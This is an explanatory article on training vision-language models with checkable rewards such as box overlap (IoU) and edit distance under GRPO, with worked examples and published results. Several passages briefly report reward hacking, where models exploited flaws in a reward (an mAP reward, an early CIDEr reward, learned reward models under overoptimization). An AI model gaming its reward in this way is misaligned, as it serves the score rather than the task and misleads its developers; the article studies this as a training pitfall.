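# Box overlap, edit distance and other checkable metrics as rewards for training vision-language models

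## What it means to train a model on a task metric

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and writes text. People use these models to describe photographs, answer questions about charts, operate software from screenshots and read scanned documents. Some of these tasks require judgement to evaluate, but others have a stored correct answer, called the reference answer, and a short program can score the model's output against it. Since early 2025, many developers have used this score directly as the reward in reinforcement learning. The model produces several outputs, the program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Researchers call the score a verifiable reward because a fixed rule computes it from the output and the reference answer. The main alternative is a learned reward model, a second network that developers train,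 usually on human or model preferences, to predict how good an output is.

Grounding and document parsing both suit this kind of training well. Grounding means locating the thing a phrase describes in an image. Given a photograph of a desk and the phrase "the mug to the left of the laptop", the model writes the pixel coordinates of the left, top, right and bottom edges of a box around the mug, such as [150, 100, 350, 300]. Document parsing means writing out a whole page as text from an image, in reading order and with its tables and formulas intact. Given an image of an invoice, the model writes out everything on the page, including lines such as "Total due: 1,250.00". Recognising the characters themselves is called optical character recognition (OCR).

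### Box overlap and edit distance

The usual score for a box is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. It runs from 0 for boxes with no overlap to 1 for identical ones. Suppose the reference box for the mug is [150, 100, 350, 300] and the model outputs [100, 100, 300, 300]. Each box is 200 pixels wide and 200 high, so each covers 40,000 pixels. They share a region 150 wide and 200 high, which is 30,000 pixels. Together they cover 40,000 + 40,000 − 30,000 = 50,000 pixels, so the IoU is 30,000 / 50,000 = 0.6.

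For text the starting point is edit distance, also known as Levenshtein distance: the least number of character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. A program finds it by filling in a table. The cell in row i and column j holds the distance between the first i characters of one text and the first j characters of the other. Each cell follows from its neighbours: a step down or a step right costs 1 (a deletion or an insertion), and a diagonal step costs 1 if the two characters differ and nothing if they match. The last cell holds the distance between the full texts. Dividing by the length of the longer text gives a number between 0 and 1, and subtracting that from 1 gives a score where higher is better:

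edit similarity = 1 − (edit distance / length of the longer text)

If the model reads the invoice total as "1,280.00" when the page has "1,250.00", the edit distance is 1, for one substitution. Both strings have eight characters, so the similarity is 1 − 1/8 = 0.875. Dropping the comma instead is one deletion and also gives 0.875.

Both scores give partial credit, which matters for training. *POCA* (2026), a paper on models that draw legible words inside images, uses edit similarity as its reward instead of an all-or-nothing check of the sentence. Such a check typically gives zero to a partly correct output, which removes most of the differences between attempts.

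### Why imitation does not optimise these scores

Models usually meet these tasks first through supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, in which training pushes the model to reproduce reference answers token by token. A token is the unit in which the model writes: a word, a piece of a word, a digit, or in some systems a whole coordinate. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the training loss, cross-entropy, is

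loss = − Σ log P(correct token at position t | image, prompt, correct tokens before t)

where the sum runs over all positions in the reference answer. Only the probability of the correct token enters the loss. Where the rest of the probability goes makes no difference at that position.

The right edge of the mug is at 350. If a model with one token per coordinate value puts probability 0.4 on 350 and 0.6 on 351, its loss at that position is −ln 0.4, about 0.92. The loss is the same if it puts the 0.6 on 950 instead. But if the model outputs its most probable value and gets the other three edges right, the box has an IoU of 0.995 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. *Hi-Token* (Zhu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in such vocabularies, where the tokens for 323 and 350 are two different categories, however close the positions are. Writing coordinates as ordinary digits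 does not remove the problem, since 351 and 950 each differ from 350 by one digit.

Text metrics don't work for boxes either, so boxes need a geometric score. *Structuring GUI Elements through Vision Language Models* (2025) notes that when the true value is 0.88, text metrics give 0.58 and 0.85 the same error.

When a model transcribes a page of text, cross-entropy adds up local errors, while a reader cares about properties of the whole transcription. *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026) lists structural errors, missing fields and wrong reading order among the faults that token-level training does not directly penalise. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues explained another problem, known as exposure bias, in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (2016). During supervised training, the model predicts each word from the correct preceding words, but in use it has only the words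 it has already generated, so an early mistake can lead to later ones.

SFT is still useful. A model that imitated every reference perfectly would score 1 on both metrics, but imitation is always imperfect, and the problem is which errors remain. Supervised training can also address this by changing the loss. *Efficient Language-to-Vision Feature Injection for Referring Single-Object Tracking* (2026) replaces the single correct coordinate with a bell-shaped target over neighbouring values, so that near misses are penalised less than distant ones. *R-VLM* (2025) adds slightly wrong boxes to the training targets and weights each by its IoU with the true box. Such changes take little effort and are probably underrated, but each one builds the geometry of a particular task into the loss by hand. It is much less clear what the "neighbours" of a whole transcribed page would be.

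### Learning from a score that has no gradient

Neural networks learn by calculating how a tiny change to each weight would alter the loss, then adjusting the weights accordingly. IoU seems to provide no such gradient. The model samples tokens from its probabilities, a parser turns the text into the four numbers that define a box, and a program computes a score, such as 0.6. A tiny change to a weight usually leaves the text unchanged, so the score doesn't change either.

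The way round this is to consider the average score over everything the model might write. That average does change smoothly with the weights, because the probabilities do. Say the model writes one of two boxes, with IoU 0.6 and 0.2, each half the time. The expected score is 0.4. Move a tenth of the probability to the better box, making it 60/40, and the expected score is 0.44, although neither box has changed. In general, with P(y) the probability of output y and R(y) its reward,

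gradient of the expected reward = average over sampled outputs of R(y) × gradient of log P(y)

The identity holds because the gradient of P(y) equals P(y) times the gradient of log P(y). The reward enters only as a multiplier, so training does not require its gradient. REINFORCE is built on this identity. Pinto, Kolesnikov and colleagues, in *Tuning computer vision models with task rewards* (2023), stress that the reward only has to be a number and need not come from a computer.

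Subtracting a fixed baseline from every reward makes the method usable in practice, because it can greatly reduce the random noise in the gradient estimate. The average gradient stays the same, since probabilities always sum to 1 and so cannot all rise together. The multiplier becomes the reward minus the baseline, which is positive for outputs that score above the baseline and negative for those below it.

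*DeepSeekMath* (2024) writes the gradients for imitation (SFT) and reinforcement learning in the same form, as a sum of log-probability gradients, each multiplied by a coefficient. In SFT, the text comes from a dataset and the coefficient is always 1, while in reinforcement learning the model generates the text and the coefficient depends on the reward. SFT normally comes first because a model that has never written a sensible box would sample thousands of outputs with zero reward and learn nothing from them. For this reason, Pinto and colleagues judged that training with REINFORCE from scratch was most likely infeasible for their vision tasks.

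### One step of GRPO

The most common algorithm in this field is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeekMath introduced. GRPO samples several outputs for the same prompt and uses their rewards to estimate a baseline, the reward the model is expected to get on that prompt. Earlier work often used PPO, which instead trains a separate critic network to estimate the baseline.

A step begins with sampling. The model receives one image and one prompt and writes a group of outputs, or rollouts. Sixteen is a common number, though *LightOnOCR* (2026) uses 28 for transcription and 14 for boxes. A parser then extracts the answer from each rollout. If it finds no valid box, the reward can simply be zero, as in the work of Zhu and colleagues. Otherwise the program computes the score. With four rollouts for the mug, whose reference box is [150, 100, 350, 300], the result might look like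 this:

| Box in the rollout | What it covers | IoU | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| [100, 100, 300, 300] | the mug, shifted left | 0.6 | +1 |
| [200, 100, 400, 300] | the mug, shifted right | 0.6 | +1 |
| [150, 100, 190, 300] | a strip of the mug | 0.2 | −1 |
| [0, 0, 500, 400] | the mug and much around it | 0.2 | −1 |

The last column holds the advantage, which says how far a rollout lies above or below its group:

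advantage = (reward − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The mean here is 0.4 and every reward lies 0.2 away from it, so the standard deviation is 0.2 and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. (This takes the standard deviation over the whole group, as *MIRL* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines it. Code that computes it by dividing by one less than the group size gives advantages of about ±0.87.) Because each advantage is divided by the standard deviation, rewards of 0.60, 0.60, 0.58 and 0.58 also produce +1, +1, −1 and −1, so a trivial difference within one group can push the model as hard as a large difference within another.

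If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, whether the boxes are all perfect or all very poor. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations such as *AgentMath*'s (2025) add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Processing the group uses computing time, but the model learns nothing about the task from it. *HunyuanOCR Technical Report* (2025) therefore describes discarding training samples whose rewards show no variance, and *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer. Partial credit makes ties less common, because four imperfect boxes that would all fail an exact-match test will rarely have the same IoU.

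The last step is the update, which raises the probability of tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in rollouts with a negative one. In the basic version, every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, so a bracket or a correct left edge is penalized along with a bad right edge. This evens out with enough samples, but it is imprecise. *Reinforcing 3D Understanding in Point-VLMs via Geometric Reward Credit Assignment* (2026) tries a more precise method, in which the tokens of each geometric field receive only the advantage for that field.

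GRPO keeps the update small in two ways, the first of which is clipping. For each token, it computes the ratio of the token's probability under the current weights to its probability when the model generated the rollout. Once that ratio passes a set limit in the rewarded direction, say above 1.2 for a token with positive advantage, moving it further doesn't increase the training objective.

The second device is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It compares the model with a frozen reference copy, normally the model as it stood at the start of reinforcement learning. For each token DeepSeekMath estimates the divergence as

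q − log q − 1, where q = probability under the reference copy / probability under the current model

The estimate is zero when the trained model and the reference copy agree, and positive otherwise. If the reference copy gives a token probability 0.2 and the trained model gives it 0.4, q is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 and the estimate is about 0.19. Training subtracts β times the estimate from the objective, where β is a coefficient. This penalty pulls the model back towards its earlier behaviour as the reward pushes it to score higher.

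There is no agreement on how strongly the penalty should pull the model back toward its starting point. DeepSeekMath sets the penalty's weight, β, to 0.04, and LightOnOCR sets it to 0.01. AgentMath and Reasoning Curriculum leave the penalty out to encourage exploration, and Zhang and colleagues also omit it. The case for dropping it is strongest when the score captures the task completely, because moving away from the starting model is then not a problem in itself. When the score is imperfect, the penalty also limits how far training can move the model to raise that score.

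Output length also complicates training on transcription. The original GRPO formula averages over the tokens of each rollout before averaging over rollouts, so a token in a long page counts for less than one in a short caption. The Xiaomi-OCR-0 developers instead give every token in the group the same weight, which they link to how much OCR outputs vary in length.

### From captions to boxes and pages

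Training a model on its own evaluation metric predates GRPO. Ranzato and colleagues applied REINFORCE to text metrics in 2015, and Rennie and colleagues, then at IBM, later made the approach work well for image captioning. They first trained their captioners with cross-entropy, then continued training on CIDEr, one of the scores the field used to judge captions. CIDEr measures how much a caption's word sequences overlap with those in human captions. Their baseline was the score of the caption the model would write if it always chose the most probable word. The best CIDEr result on the public evaluation server rose from 104.9 to 114.7.

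In their comparison of training metrics, each metric rose most when the model was trained on it. Training on CIDEr also raised the other three scores. Training on METEOR, another caption score, raised METEOR from 24.1 to 25.9 but lowered CIDEr from 90.9 to 80.5. An early version of the CIDEr reward also produced many fragments such as "with a", until the researchers counted the end-of-sentence marker as a word, which lowered the reward for unfinished sentences. The captions therefore depended on the choice of metric and even on a detail of its implementation.

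Pinto and colleagues, at Google, applied the method to tasks whose output is not prose. Their object detector wrote boxes as a sequence of tokens, and they judged it by mean average precision, or mAP, a detection score averaged over object categories and overlap thresholds. Because mAP is not a sum of scores for individual images, they used a substitute reward that could be calculated for each image. It counted the objects the model found correctly and subtracted 0.3 for each duplicate box. They trained the model's confidence values separately. mAP rose from 39.2 to 54.3, compared with 47.1 for a similar earlier detector that relied on many hand-made adjustments. The same method raised their captioning model's CIDEr score from 120.0 to 134.5. They also warned that a higher reward does not guarantee better results in the intended use, since a model may exploit weaknesses in how the reward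 is defined.

To find out what reward training had changed in these models, Pinto and colleagues sampled 10,000 captions from each. Before tuning, the best one per cent already scored very highly, but fewer than 5 per cent had an expected reward above 125. After tuning, more than half did. DeepSeekMath reports a similar result for mathematics, where reinforcement learning improved the answer that a majority of samples agreed on, but not the chance that at least one sample was right. In *Detect Anything via Next Point Prediction* (2025), a GRPO stage with far fewer samples than the SFT stage improved every coordinate benchmark. These results suggest that the training mostly makes a model produce reliably what it could already produce occasionally. If so, a reward cannot help much with a page that the model misreads in every rollout.

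DeepSeekMath had used GRPO with a learned reward model. For reasoning tasks, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) replaced that model with a rule that checked the final answer to a mathematics problem, test cases that checked program code, and a second rule that checked the output format. DeepSeek said it made this change because it had found learned reward models prone to reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward through behaviour that does not serve the task. The model trained with these checks, without any SFT, improved from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. DeepSeek kept learned reward models for qualities such as helpfulness, where no rule was available, but used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final training stage because it had found that longer exposure could lead to hacking.

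Boxes were an obvious next candidate because image datasets already held millions of them as reference answers. Within months, R1-V applied GRPO to counting objects, *Visual-RFT* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used IoU as a reward for detection, and *VLM-R1* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used it for locating what a single phrase describes. In later work on document parsing, *Diffusion Drafts, AR Verifies* (2026) rewards plain text by edit similarity, and *MinerU2.5-Pro* (2026) uses edit distance for text and box overlap for page layout, with 16 rollouts per sample. The MinerU2.5-Pro developers took these rewards directly from the metrics they use to evaluate the finished model.

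## Deciding whether a rule can score the task

A task can have a metric and still be unsuitable for this kind of training. Captioning had several metrics long before GRPO, yet training captioning models on METEOR lowered their CIDEr scores. A rule can replace a learned reward model when a program can find the answer in the output, the reference answer is correct, few other answers are equally good, and the score rises as the output improves.

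Telling the model how to write its answer is most of what a rule needs to find it. Shen and colleagues had their model put its box between answer tags in a fixed data format, and gave a separate reward of 1 for following the format and 0 otherwise. Without an agreed format, a correct box in an unexpected place may score the same as no box.

Tasks with several equally good answers are harder to score with a rule. A phrase that refers to one mug has one correct box, within a few pixels, but a chart transcribed as a table can have many correct versions because its entries can be listed in different orders. *HunyuanOCR-1.5* (2026) therefore trains its document-parsing model with a chart reward that ignores order.

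Formulas have a similar problem. LaTeX, the usual notation for typeset mathematics, allows both `\frac{a}{b}` and `a \over b` for the same fraction, and edit distance counts the difference as an error. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DocPO*, found that a plain edit-distance reward lowered their model's score on a set of hard formulas from 86.69 to 85.89, though the score on a more general benchmark rose slightly, from 92.61 to 92.86. They then based most of the reward on a language model's judgement of whether two formulas meant the same, and gave no credit for formulas that failed to compile. The scores rose to 87.69 and 93.93. These differences are small but in the expected direction.

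### Boxes, text, counts and open questions

Kimi K2.5 is a trillion-parameter model from Moonshot AI that takes both text and images. Its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes using a separate rule to score each visual task with a definite answer, and learned judges to score general requests. *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes much the same division for a smaller model from Kuaishou, a Chinese video company.

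| Task | Reward | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes | balance of missed and surplus boxes, with partial credit from IoU | Kimi K2.5 |
| Boxes | IoU after pairing each predicted box with a reference box, less a penalty for duplicates | Keye-VL-2.0 |
| Points | credit that falls with distance from the reference point | Kimi K2.5 |
| Polygons | IoU of the areas inside the two outlines | Kimi K2.5 |
| Reading text | normalised edit distance | Kimi K2.5 |
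| Reading text | match after evening out case, spacing and punctuation | Keye-VL-2.0 |
| Counting | difference from the true count | Kimi K2.5 |
| Counting | exact match only | Keye-VL-2.0 |
| Spatial relations without a simple test | model judge, scoring −1, 0 or 1 | Keye-VL-2.0 |
| Detailed video captions | language-model judge | Keye-VL-2.0 |
| General requests | generative reward models | Kimi K2.5 |

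Both developers use rules for boxes, text and counts, but they disagree about partial credit for counting. Suppose a photograph shows twelve mugs and four rollouts answer 9, 11, 11 and 14. Under exact match all four get zero, so the model learns nothing from the image. A reward based on the difference gives the two answers of 11 the highest score. The rule also changes which answer is best when the model is unsure. If the model assigns a 40 per cent chance to two objects, 30 per cent to six and 30 per cent to seven, the expected reward under exact match is highest for two, the most likely count. If the reward falls in proportion to the error, the best answer is six, the median. The choice of rule therefore depends on whether the user needs the exact number or a rough estimate.

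Open questions are different because they often have no short list of right answers. Keye-VL-2.0 uses a model judge for spatial questions that involve orientation, interaction or common sense about a scene. For video captions, the judge grades the people and actions described, the setting, any text on screen, the order of events, invented details and how much of the video the caption covers. A rule can still score other questions about the same video. When the task is to say when an event happens, Keye-VL-2.0 uses the overlap of two time intervals, which is IoU in one dimension.

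For general requests, Kimi K2.5's generative reward models grade qualities that would be very hard to capture in a rule, such as helpfulness, relevance, level of detail and the appearance of what the model makes. A generative reward model is a language model that writes an assessment instead of only producing a number. The developers use several sets of grading criteria, partly to reduce reward hacking. They also use an ordinary language model to check answers to visual puzzles that the developers generated.

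Developers can sometimes rewrite an open question so that a rule can score it. "What has changed between these two pictures?" has many acceptable answers in prose. Keye-VL-2.0's developers make the second picture by applying known edits to the first, then ask the model for boxes around the changed regions. For geometry, chemical formulas and circuit diagrams, they ask for a list of edits in a small formal language. They include pairs with no edits, so the model also has to learn to report nothing. They also vary the colours, layout or viewpoint without changing the correct answer, because otherwise the model could solve the task by comparing pixels. This removes the need for a judge, but the model practises on program-made edits, which may not resemble the differences people care about in real photographs.

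### What a learned reward model costs and what it adds

Rules take much less computation to run than model judges. *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning for a document-parsing model. In a typical step, the model transcribes 64 pages twelve times each, producing 768 transcriptions to score. Edit distance needs only the two texts, while a vision-language judge would have to process an image and a long transcription each time. Judges can also be larger than the model being trained. In Keye-VL-2.0's general reinforcement learning, the reward system runs on a model with 72 billion parameters, while the model in training has 30 billion and uses only 3 billion at a time. Wang and colleagues avoid a separately trained reward model for tables partly because training one takes additional data and computing time.

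But a rule needs a reference answer for every training image, and good references are expensive. A learned reward model needs labelled examples for training, but it can then score images that have no reference. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MonkeyOCR v1.5 Technical Report*, took this approach with tables. Their model writes each table as HTML, and a program renders the HTML back into an image. Errors such as a missing column are easy to see when that image is compared with the original page. The team trained a vision-language model to make the comparison, because a pixel-by-pixel comparison would not work when fonts, line widths and spacing differ even in a correct table.

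Each training example for the reward model paired a correct table with a wrong one. The team made some of the wrong tables by damaging correct ones, and sampled others from the model they wanted to improve so that the reward model would learn to recognize that model's typical mistakes. During GRPO, the reward model took the page image, the HTML and the rendered image, and predicted whether the HTML reproduced the table correctly, so the team could train on tables that nobody had transcribed.

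The finished system scored 91.99 for tables on OmniDocBench, a widely used document benchmark, against 90.89 for PaddleOCR-VL, the best earlier system in the comparison. The lead was larger on a set of complex tables, though the report gives it as 8.2 per cent in one place and 9.2 per cent in another. Because the systems differ in much more than the reward, it is unclear how much the reward model contributed. The reward model is still an interesting middle case between a rule and a model of human preferences. It was trained on right and wrong tables, not on preferences, so it is meant to measure correctness, as a rule would, and its judgements can be checked against a right answer.

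Rules are also more consistent than learned reward models. The same output and reference always give the same edit distance, and two outputs with the same errors lose the same amount. A learned reward model can score two equivalent outputs differently for reasons that are hard to trace. But consistency has limited value when the rule measures the wrong thing. For example, edit distance always penalises `a \over b` when the reference is `\frac{a}{b}`, even though both render as the same fraction.

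The usual argument against learned reward models is that training can exploit them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using a large reward model in place of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the larger model's score rose at first and then fell. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem without removing it. Developers still work around it, which is why DeepSeek used preference rewards only briefly and late in training, and why Kimi K2.5 used several sets of criteria.

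This argument also applies to rules. Any score that only approximates the real goal can diverge from it under enough optimisation, and a rule is often a cruder approximation than a learned model. But a rule is more practical to fix because developers can read it. When a model finds a loophole, they can usually work out what it is and change a line of code. With a learned reward model, they have to guess at the flaw from examples, collect more data and train again.

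I expect the choice to be easy for most boxes and plain text, where a rule captures nearly everything that matters, and for open conversation, where it captures almost nothing. Tables, charts and formulas are in between.

### Where the reference answers come from

A rule's score is only as reliable as the reference it uses, and many references come from other models. Rangapur and colleagues describe the sources of theirs unusually clearly. They used 11,234 pages for reinforcement learning. For half of them, a teacher model wrote the reference from the page image alone. For another 10.9 per cent, the teacher could also use the text stored in the PDF file. The program that generated the page supplied the reference for 32.7 per cent, and the references for the remaining 6.4 per cent came directly from the PDF text.

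So for half of these pages, the "verifiable" reward measures agreement with a teacher model's reading of the same image. If the teacher misread the invoice total as "1,280.00", a student that reads it correctly scores 0.875, and one that repeats the mistake scores 1. Random mistakes mostly add noise because the student cannot predict them, but systematic mistakes are worse because it can learn them. For instance, a teacher that corrects misprints in the page would train its student to do the same.

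Rangapur and colleagues include this fault in the list of errors they look for when preparing references for SFT. A second vision-language model checks each transcription against the image, and if the page is a digital PDF, a program also compares the transcription with the stored text. A larger model tries to correct pages that fail, and people handle only what it cannot fix. Scanned pages have no stored text, so they always go to the larger model. These checks are sensible, but for scans they mostly consist of one model checking another, and both may misread the same faint character in the same way.

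References from a generator avoid this problem because the program has an exact record of what it put on the page. They also allow training on tables thousands of tokens long, which are hard to find and tedious to transcribe. But generated pages are less realistic. Rangapur and colleagues try to limit this by copying styles and templates from real documents.

The model's own rollouts can help find bad references. Before training, Rangapur and colleagues sampled eight transcriptions of each candidate page and set aside 6,096 pages on which the samples agreed. The model had transcribed 4,713 of these correctly and 1,215 uniformly badly. On the other 168, the reference looked suspect. That is 2.8 per cent of the pages set aside, but it is not an error rate for the whole collection, because the test cannot detect a bad reference on a page where the samples differ.

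Human labels have errors too. The standard datasets for locating what a phrase describes are RefCOCO, RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg, which pair short phrases such as "far left person" with boxes in photographs. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Referring Expression Comprehension Evaluation in the Era of Large Multimodal Models*, checked the validation and test sets by hand. They found errors in 14 per cent of the annotations in RefCOCO, 24 per cent in RefCOCO+ and 5 per cent in RefCOCOg. The errors included typos, phrases that did not fit the boxed object, and inaccurate boxes. Removing the faulty items raised the tested models' scores by 1.57 to 3.08 points.

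However, those error rates overstate the damage to a reward. CogVLM-Grounding, one of the models in the comparison, scored 92.44 per cent on all 21,586 RefCOCO annotations and 94.58 per cent on the 18,532 that remained after cleaning, so it matched the reference box on about 79 per cent of the faulty items. The figure for RefCOCO+ is about 80 per cent. Many of the faults must therefore be minor, such as a misspelt word, unless the model had learned to reproduce them. Chen and colleagues did not check the training sets, which a reward would use. The training labels probably have similar problems, but the rate can't be calculated from these figures.

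Even so, label errors matter when models have similar scores. *Interpretable Zero-shot Referring Expression Comprehension with Query-driven Scene Graphs* (2026) still cites them as one of the limits on RefCOCO scores. *RePOPE* (2025) corrected the labels of a benchmark that tests whether models can tell if an object is present in a COCO photograph. RefCOCO's images also come from COCO. Errors were more common among the "yes" labels than the "no" labels, and correcting them changed the ranking of the models considerably.

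A labelling error has no effect in GRPO if the model never makes the same mistake, but GRPO strongly reinforces a mistake that the model makes occasionally. Suppose a photograph has two mugs, the phrase describes the left-hand one, and the annotator boxed the right-hand one by mistake. SFT pushes the model towards the wrong mug every time the image comes up. With GRPO and eight rollouts, if all eight box the left-hand mug and none overlaps the reference, every reward is zero and the image has no effect. But if one rollout boxes the right-hand mug, its advantage is √7, or about +2.6, and the seven correct rollouts get about −0.4 each.

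### Whether the reward adds anything to imitation

Anyone with trustworthy reference answers could also use them for SFT, which is simpler and cheaper. Shen and colleagues compared the two directly. They started from Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, a vision-language model with about three billion parameters, and trained it on the RefCOCO, RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg training sets. One copy learned by SFT, and the other by GRPO with IoU as the reward for accuracy. They then tested both on the same three datasets and on LISA-Grounding, where finding the object takes some reasoning. A phrase there might describe a goalkeeper by role, for example, and not by position or shirt colour. After 600 steps the accuracies were:

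| Test set | Before training (%) | After SFT (%) | After GRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO | 88.70 | 88.70 | 90.55 |
| RefCOCO+ | 81.95 | 82.25 | 84.30 |
| RefCOCOg | 86.05 | 85.95 | 87.10 |
| LISA-Grounding | 56.51 | 54.82 | 63.14 |

The 8.3-point gap on LISA-Grounding is unlikely to come from a lucky choice of checkpoint. From step 100 onwards, the SFT model's checkpoints scored between 54.8 and 56.5 and the GRPO model's between 61.3 and 63.1. But the result comes from one small base model, with one score per checkpoint and no indication of how much a second run would differ.

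By step 100, the GRPO model had made about four-fifths of its eventual improvement on LISA-Grounding, reaching 61.82, but its RefCOCO score had not moved. If training on IoU had simply made the model draw better boxes, RefCOCO should have improved too. The model may instead have become better at reasoning about the phrase before answering. The GRPO format included a passage of reasoning before the box, whereas the RefCOCO references contain no reasoning for SFT to imitate. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the metric with the effect of reasoning first.

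SFT may also have been at a disadvantage. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, was one in a million for both methods. Rangapur and colleagues used the same rate for reinforcement learning on a model of similar size, but a peak rate ten times higher for SFT. The SFT model in the comparison barely changed even on the datasets it was trained on, which could mean that the rate was too low or that the base model had little left to learn from those datasets. GRPO also used more computation per example, since it generated eight rollouts for each prompt.

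Other results from the same team show that the advantage depends on the training data. In object detection, the model has to find every instance of several categories. With training data that describes objects in full sentences, GRPO raised mAP on a subset of COCO from 14.2 to 21.1, compared with 18.5 for SFT. Training on COCO's own short category labels instead lowered mAP to 12.6, even though the test images also came from COCO. An unmodified mAP reward also lowered the score, to 11.8, because the model learned to exploit the reward.

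For documents, Wang and colleagues found that an edit-distance reward cut the normalised edit distance of transcribed text from 0.0358 to 0.0238 on OmniDocBench, and from 0.0910 to 0.0330 on their harder test set. Table scores rose from 89.30 to 90.05 and from 83.20 to 86.01, respectively. These gains are useful, and the text improvement on the harder set is large. However, the starting model had learned from coarse annotations of full pages, while the reinforcement learning stage used a separate, more finely annotated dataset. Some of the improvement may come from the better data, and the natural comparison would be further SFT on that data.

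Kimi K2.5, a much larger model, had no images in its SFT data and relied on reinforcement learning to develop visual skills already present from pre-training. In preliminary experiments, SFT on text and images together gave much worse results on visual tasks that involve using tools, possibly because the developers lacked good visual examples. Visual reinforcement learning also raised scores on text-only tests. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, the score rose from 84.7 to 86.4 per cent. The training mixed grounding, counting and document tasks with science and mathematics problems, so these text-only gains cannot be attributed to the box and text rewards alone.

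## Turning box overlap into a reward

IoU ranges from 0 to 1, so the simplest reward for a box is the IoU itself. Many developers modify it before training, and this affects which rollouts GRPO reinforces.

### One box, three rewards

Raw IoU gives partial credit for any overlap. A pass mark gives 1 to a box with an IoU above 0.5 and 0 to any other. *Boosting the Generalization and Reasoning of Vision Language Models* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2025) uses a pass mark both to train small models on RefCOCO phrases and to test them, so the models are trained on the same score that the paper reports. *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* (Köksal and Alatan, 2025) uses a quantised reward, which lies between the two. It gives 1 for an IoU of 0.7 or more, the raw IoU from 0.4 to 0.7, and 0 below 0.4.

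Suppose four rollouts for one phrase have IoUs of 0.82, 0.74, 0.55 and 0.30. Their advantages under each reward are:

| IoU | Raw IoU | Pass mark at 0.5 | Quantised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | +1.09 | +0.58 | +0.88 |
| 0.74 | +0.69 | +0.58 | +0.88 |
| 0.55 | −0.26 | +0.58 | −0.21 |
| 0.30 | −1.51 | −1.73 | −1.55 |

The rewards differ most on the 0.55 box. The pass mark makes it more likely, by as much as the 0.82 box, while the other two rewards make it less likely. The quantised reward is 1 for every box with an overlap of 0.7 or more, so it jumps from 0.69 to 1 when the overlap rises from 0.69 to 0.70.

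A low pass mark also rewards vague boxes when the model is unsure which object the phrase means. Suppose two mugs of the same height overlap in a photograph, one spanning 0 to 200 pixels across and the other 150 to 350, and the model gives each a 50 per cent chance of being the right mug. A box around both has an IoU of 200/350, or 0.57, with either mug, so it always passes at 0.5, while a perfect box around one mug passes only half the time. Under raw IoU, both choices average 0.57. Under the quantised reward, the box around both scores slightly higher on average, 0.57 against 0.50. Only a stricter pass mark, such as 0.7, clearly favours the box around one mug.

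Köksal and Alatan chose the quantised form because an earlier study had found it more stable and balanced across benchmarks. They trained a model with two billion parameters on satellite images. Training on 128 examples, only 44 of which asked for a box, raised the share of its boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5 from 9.5 to 51.7 per cent on a grounding test. Training on 16 examples without boxes, which covered only questions about images and scene classification, still raised the share to 31.8 per cent. So about half of the improvement did not need a box reward, and may have come from the model learning to answer in the expected form. Training on a single grounding example lowered the share slightly, to 8.5 per cent.

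### A threshold that tightens during training

A fixed threshold is hard to choose because a low one stops separating good boxes from mediocre ones early in training, while a high one gives most early rollouts no reward. *One RL to See Them All* (2025), from the Chinese company MiniMax, proposes raising the threshold as the model improves. The paper describes V-Triune, a system that trains one model jointly on eight kinds of task, from mathematics and puzzles to grounding, detection and OCR. V-Triune's box reward is the raw IoU if that reaches the threshold, and 0 otherwise. The threshold is 0.85 for the first 10 per cent of training steps, 0.95 for the next 15 per cent and 0.99 for the rest.

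Before adopting this schedule, the developers considered the common threshold of 0.5, but judged it too lenient beside the exact-match rewards of the reasoning tasks. Boxes shifted in different directions from the object could all earn a similarly high reward, so the model had no clear target. Under this lenient reward, performance on COCO images with a single object fell late in training. A fixed threshold of 0.99 removed the ambiguity, but most rollouts earned 0 at the start, a problem the schedule is meant to fix. The developers adopted the schedule after comparing it with the fixed 0.99 threshold on COCO images with several objects and on a set of phrases that use negation. In a separate comparison, a thresholded IoU reward performed about as well as one based on mAP and was easier to interpret and control.

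The finished models gained between 2.1 and 14.1 points on MEGA-Bench, a collection of over 400 visual tasks. Those gains come from training on all eight kinds of task, so they do not show how much the schedule contributed.

A threshold of 0.99 is very strict. If a mug is 200 pixels wide, a box one pixel too far to the right has an IoU of 199/201 and just passes. A box two pixels too far has an IoU of 198/202, or 0.98, and fails. Few annotators place edges that precisely. When only one rollout in a group passes, all the others get the same negative advantage, whether they missed by two pixels or boxed the wrong object. Over many images, the reward still pushes the model towards the box an annotator is most likely to have drawn, but the signal from any single group is very noisy. The strict threshold therefore makes most sense late in training, when the model rarely picks the wrong object.

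### Boxes that miss the object

Even raw IoU is 0 for every box that doesn't overlap the reference, however close the box is. If every rollout in a group misses, the model gets no training signal from that group.

Generalised IoU, or GIoU, is a standard remedy from ordinary object detection. It uses the smallest box that encloses both the prediction and the reference, and subtracts the share of that box which neither of them covers:

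GIoU = IoU − (enclosing area − union area) / enclosing area

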